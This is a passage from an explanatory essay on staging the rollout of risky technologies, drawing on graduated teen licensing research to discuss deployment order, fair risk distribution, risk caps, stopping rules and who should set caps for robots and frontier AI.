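Because 18-year-olds crash more often than 16-year-olds, a 12% rise at 18 represents nearly as many fatal crashes as a 26% fall at 16. At the average rates in the study, the rise is about 5.5 more fatal crashes a year per 100,000 people, and the fall is about 7.3 fewer. For ages 16 to 19 combined, fatal crashes fell by an estimated 3%, and the data were consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 3% rise.

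Later reviews dispute the increase at 18. *Graduated driver licensing and motor vehicle crashes involving teenage drivers* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues) combined studies of individual states and one Canadian province. *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (Masten, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) combined 14 studies, including some that covered most or all states.

| Work | Crashes counted | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 |
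|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masten, Foss and Marshall | Fatal | 26% fewer | No clear change | 12% more |
| Zhu, Cummings and colleagues | Causing injury or death | 22% fewer | 6% fewer | No change |
| Masten, Thomas and colleagues | All kinds combined | 16% fewer | 11% fewer | No reliable change |

The estimate of no change at 18 comes from only four studies, and Zhu, Cummings and colleagues call their findings exploratory. They also counted injury crashes, which could mask a rise in deaths alone. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* cites another study by Fell and colleagues that found more fatal crashes at 18. Masten led both the original study and the 2015 review, in which he and his co-authors accepted that the question was unresolved.

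Evidence from Ohio suggests how the harm could move. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) followed people who took their first driving test there in 2018. Applicants under 18 had to complete professional training and 50 hours of practice, and hold a learner's permit for six months, but those who had turned 18 were exempt. In their first year with a licence, people licensed at 18 had about 180 crashes per 1,000 drivers, the highest rate of any age group under 25, compared with 130 for those licensed at 16. Part of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for neighbourhood income and education, test results and time with a permit. But people choose when to apply, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

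Harm could also move from drivers to other road users, since a teenager who can't drive to a party may walk there in the dark. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues looked for this in national data from 1995 to 2012, in *Association of Graduated Driver Licensing With Driver, Non-Driver, and Total Fatalities*. They found no clear increase in deaths among 16-year-old passengers, pedestrians or cyclists, and total traffic deaths at that age were 11% lower. They estimate that graduated licensing programmes saved the lives of 966 sixteen-year-olds. Total deaths among 17-year-olds didn't change.

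The licensing rules very probably prevented deaths at 16, but some of those deaths may only have been delayed until 18. The rules seem to work mostly by keeping teenagers from driving. The 2015 review found no reliable fall in crashes per licensed driver at 16 or 17. *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws, Teen Licensure, and Vehicular Fatalities* reports that a minimum age of 16 and a half for driving alone cut deaths by 14% and licences by 35%. If deaths fell because teenagers drove less, the benefit may end when the restriction does.

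An ordering policy is weak if a developer can avoid it by waiting, as new drivers can when staged licensing ends at 18. If a regulator requires staged testing only in a robot's first year, a company could keep the robot in a warehouse for a year and then send it straight to the night junction. Staged licensing in Australia typically covers all applicants under 25, so they have less to gain by waiting (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018, *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*). A developer's gates between environments should depend on what the system has done rather than how long it has existed.

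The comparison with teenagers has limits. A teenager matures while waiting, but a robot in a warehouse doesn't. Each teenager also has to learn separately, whereas engineers who find a fault in one robot can fix it in every robot. Waiting alone therefore achieves less for machines than for teenagers, and a little well-supervised practice achieves more.

### Who should bear the early risk?

A fair distribution of risk can mean several things. One precise version is to minimise the heaviest burden on any group. If the company starts in the square, people there bear 3 units of expected harm and people on the campus bear 0.4. If it starts on the campus, people in the square bear 2.7 and people on the campus bear 1. This aim therefore favours starting on the campus, even though the total expected harm is 0.3 units higher. That increase is a serious objection, since the people who suffer the extra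 harm might take little comfort in a more even distribution.

One reason to look beyond total harm is that it can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose self-driving cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 80, but cyclists' deaths rise from 10 to 20. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) suggests that society might reject such a trade even though fewer people die. Koopman and Widen argue that a safe vehicle must reduce total harm, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and avoid driving negligently. Waymo's record so far suggests that its cars have not shifted risk onto pedestrians, but another company's cars might.

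An ordering policy could start with users who know the risks and accept them, but people can consent more freely in some environments than in others. A student who orders lunch from a robot can read a warning and order from somewhere else, while an employee whose manager asks for volunteers has less freedom to refuse. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, so a robotaxi passenger can't accept a risk on behalf of the cyclist in the next lane.

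A company can't ask every bystander for consent, so it needs a substitute. It can start where people can easily avoid the robots, publish where and when they run, and promise to compensate anyone the robots injure, regardless of fault. A public body that represents the people at risk can decide whether to allow the trial. Even then, some people will want stricter conditions. In *Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Transport Injustices* (2024), one interviewee wanted developers to deal with the safety of pedestrians and other vulnerable people before automated cars progressed much further.

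Another answer is to start with the people who have most to gain, as doctors do when they give a toxic new cancer drug to patients who have run out of standard treatments. A blind person may gain far more from a robotaxi than someone who owns a car. The larger benefit makes the risk more worthwhile for the person who takes it. But someone with few alternatives is also less able to refuse, so a developer shouldn't treat their eagerness as proof that the risk is acceptable. The argument also doesn't justify the risk to bystanders, who may gain nothing.

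Companies may also start where the rules are weakest. RAND reported in 2017 that many cities were competing to host self-driving tests, hoping for a share of a market estimated to be worth $42 billion by 2025. Officials may accept the risk for good reasons, such as jobs or better transport, but the people hit by the cars may not be the ones who get the jobs. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (2026), a review for the District of Columbia's transport department (DDOT), calls for integrated federal and state rules and for equitable deployment. A useful check on a company's motives is whether it would run the same stage, with the same safeguards, in the neighbourhood where its executives live.

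### A cap first, then harm and delay

A company can respect several of these aims by using one as a limit and the others to choose within it. It first sets a cap on the chance of irrecoverable loss over the whole rollout and discards every plan that exceeds it. From the remaining plans, it picks the one with the lowest combined cost of harm and delay:

minimise H + cD, provided that P(irrecoverable loss) ≤ α

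Here H is the expected recoverable harm, D is the length of the delay, c is the harm per month of delay, and α is the cap. The company can add a separate cap for each group it wants to protect, such as pedestrians. The formula has no term for early detection because finding a fault sooner already lowers the harm and delay that follow.

Suppose the cap is 0.7%. If the robot certainly has the fault, the company can't start unsupervised on the campus or in the square, because the chances of a fatal accident are 0.9% and 1%. It can add the earlier stage with an employee beside each robot, which had a 0.4 probability of revealing the fault and caused 0.1 units of harm. If the employees can also prevent any fatal accident during that stage, two plans meet the cap.

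| Plan | Expected harm | Chance of a fatal accident |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised square, then square, then campus | 2.14 | 0.60% |
| Supervised square, then campus, then square | 2.32 | 0.54% |

If we ignore any difference in delay, the company should open the square before the campus, because that order does less harm. With a cap of 0.55%, it would have to open the campus first. In either case, it can't drop the supervised stage to save the months it takes, however impatient its customers are.

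The probability that the robot has any fault affects whether a plan meets a cap, although it didn't affect the order when the only aim was to reduce expected harm. If there is only a 50% chance of a fault, every plan's chance of a fatal accident halves, and even the unsupervised plans meet the 0.7% cap.

A cap on risk should cover the whole programme, because risks that stay within a monthly or per-stage limit can still add up to a large total. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has suggested capping each frontier company's existential risk at 1% a month. A company that stayed at that level for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. With five such companies, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 45% if their risks were independent.

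Sometimes no plan meets the cap without an unacceptable delay. Gan considers a monthly cap close to 1% and a rule that AI development may finish at most 12 months late. In his scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so the developer has at most 30. Without new protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all the developer's computing power, each halving would take about 2.9 months, for a total of about 17. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the developer couldn't meet both the cap and the deadline, even by using all its computing power for safety research.

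Gan also calculates what happens when a developer does safety research first and then follows its original development path, with spare computing power still going to safety. Near the lowest productivity at which this works, the total chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. The example still shows that a developer can stay within a monthly risk limit throughout and leave a total chance of catastrophe as high as 8%.

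### Stopping, going back and repeating a stage

An initial plan can meet the cap and still prove too dangerous as new evidence arrives. The company should decide in advance what would make it stop the rollout, and name someone with the authority to stop it. An injury is an obvious reason to stop, but a harmless event that contradicts the safety case, such as crossing on red, can also be enough. So can a monitoring failure, because the company would no longer know whether anything had gone wrong.

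After stopping, the company should return to the last setting for which its evidence still holds. It should do this everywhere the fault could exist, as Waymo did when it paused freeway rides even in states that hadn't ordered a pause. Some faults also cause harm that goes unnoticed in easy settings. If the robots have been handing over the wrong bags, they would do the same to students back on the campus, so the company should suspend deliveries until it has repaired the fault.

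After engineers change the system, the company has to repeat every stage whose result the change could affect. A new instruction about one junction may require only a short supervised trial there. If the company replaces the model that controls the robot's driving, it should repeat the whole sequence, though it can go faster where it has good reason to think the new version is no worse. When the old version is dangerous, delaying a repair until it has passed every stage may do more harm than releasing an imperfect one. The company could then suspend the service or release the repair in small, quick steps.

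Risk that the company has already taken should still count towards the cap. Otherwise, the company could survive a stage with a 1% chance of disaster, reset the count after each update and keep taking the same risk indefinitely.

### What people would have to estimate

To use the rule, people have to estimate how likely the system is to have a serious fault, how likely each stage is to reveal that fault, and how much harm each stage would do. They also have to put a value on delay. Early stages can improve most of these estimates, but they reveal very little about irrecoverable accidents. To show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that a stage has less than a 0.1% chance of such an accident, a company would have to run the stage about 3,000 times without one.

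The estimate therefore has to come mainly from engineering arguments, and somebody outside the project should try to prove them wrong. The company can also make the estimate less important by limiting what the system can do. A light robot that can't exceed walking pace is less likely to kill anyone, whatever fault it has. An AI agent that can spend at most £500 can't bankrupt its owner through payments, though it might still leak a customer's records.

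Such limits are easier to check than probabilities. Gan makes a similar comparison between rules for AI developers. Assessors can enforce a pause by checking only how the company uses its computers, but they have to judge the danger itself to enforce a ceiling on it. However, a rule that is easy to check may leave the risk higher than anyone intended, because it fixes what the developer does and lets the danger vary.

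### Who should set the cap?

A developer knows its system best, so it should propose the order of settings and estimate what each would reveal. It shouldn't set the cap alone, because it receives much of the benefit while other people bear much of the harm. Making it pay for the harm would help but might not be enough. Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxes meant to reflect an algorithm's harm don't produce the best result when developers disagree about the risks and regulators can't observe what they believe. A developer that is sure its system is safe doesn't expect to owe the tax, so the tax won't slow it down.

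A public authority that answers to the people at risk is better placed to set the cap, and independent assessors should check the developer's estimates. A city could set the cap for robots at its junctions. An AI model that people can use anywhere needs at least a national cap, and preferably an international one, or developers will go to the most permissive country. The authority also has to divide the total among companies, because otherwise each could stay under its own cap while together they created a risk that nobody had approved.

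The authority has to keep to its policy even when a popular product is waiting. Among the policies that give the best protection in the worst case, the adjustable cap on growth that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This result depends on their assumption that growth is irreversible, which fits published model weights better than a fleet of robots.

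Officials may still set the cap too low, because the public is more likely to blame them for a death caused by something they approved than for one they could have prevented by acting sooner. Waiting can also cause irrecoverable loss, as when a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy loses the use of his arms before a treatment reaches him. When the authority sets a cap, it should publish together its estimates of the irrecoverable losses from waiting and from going ahead, so that people at risk from either can challenge the decision.
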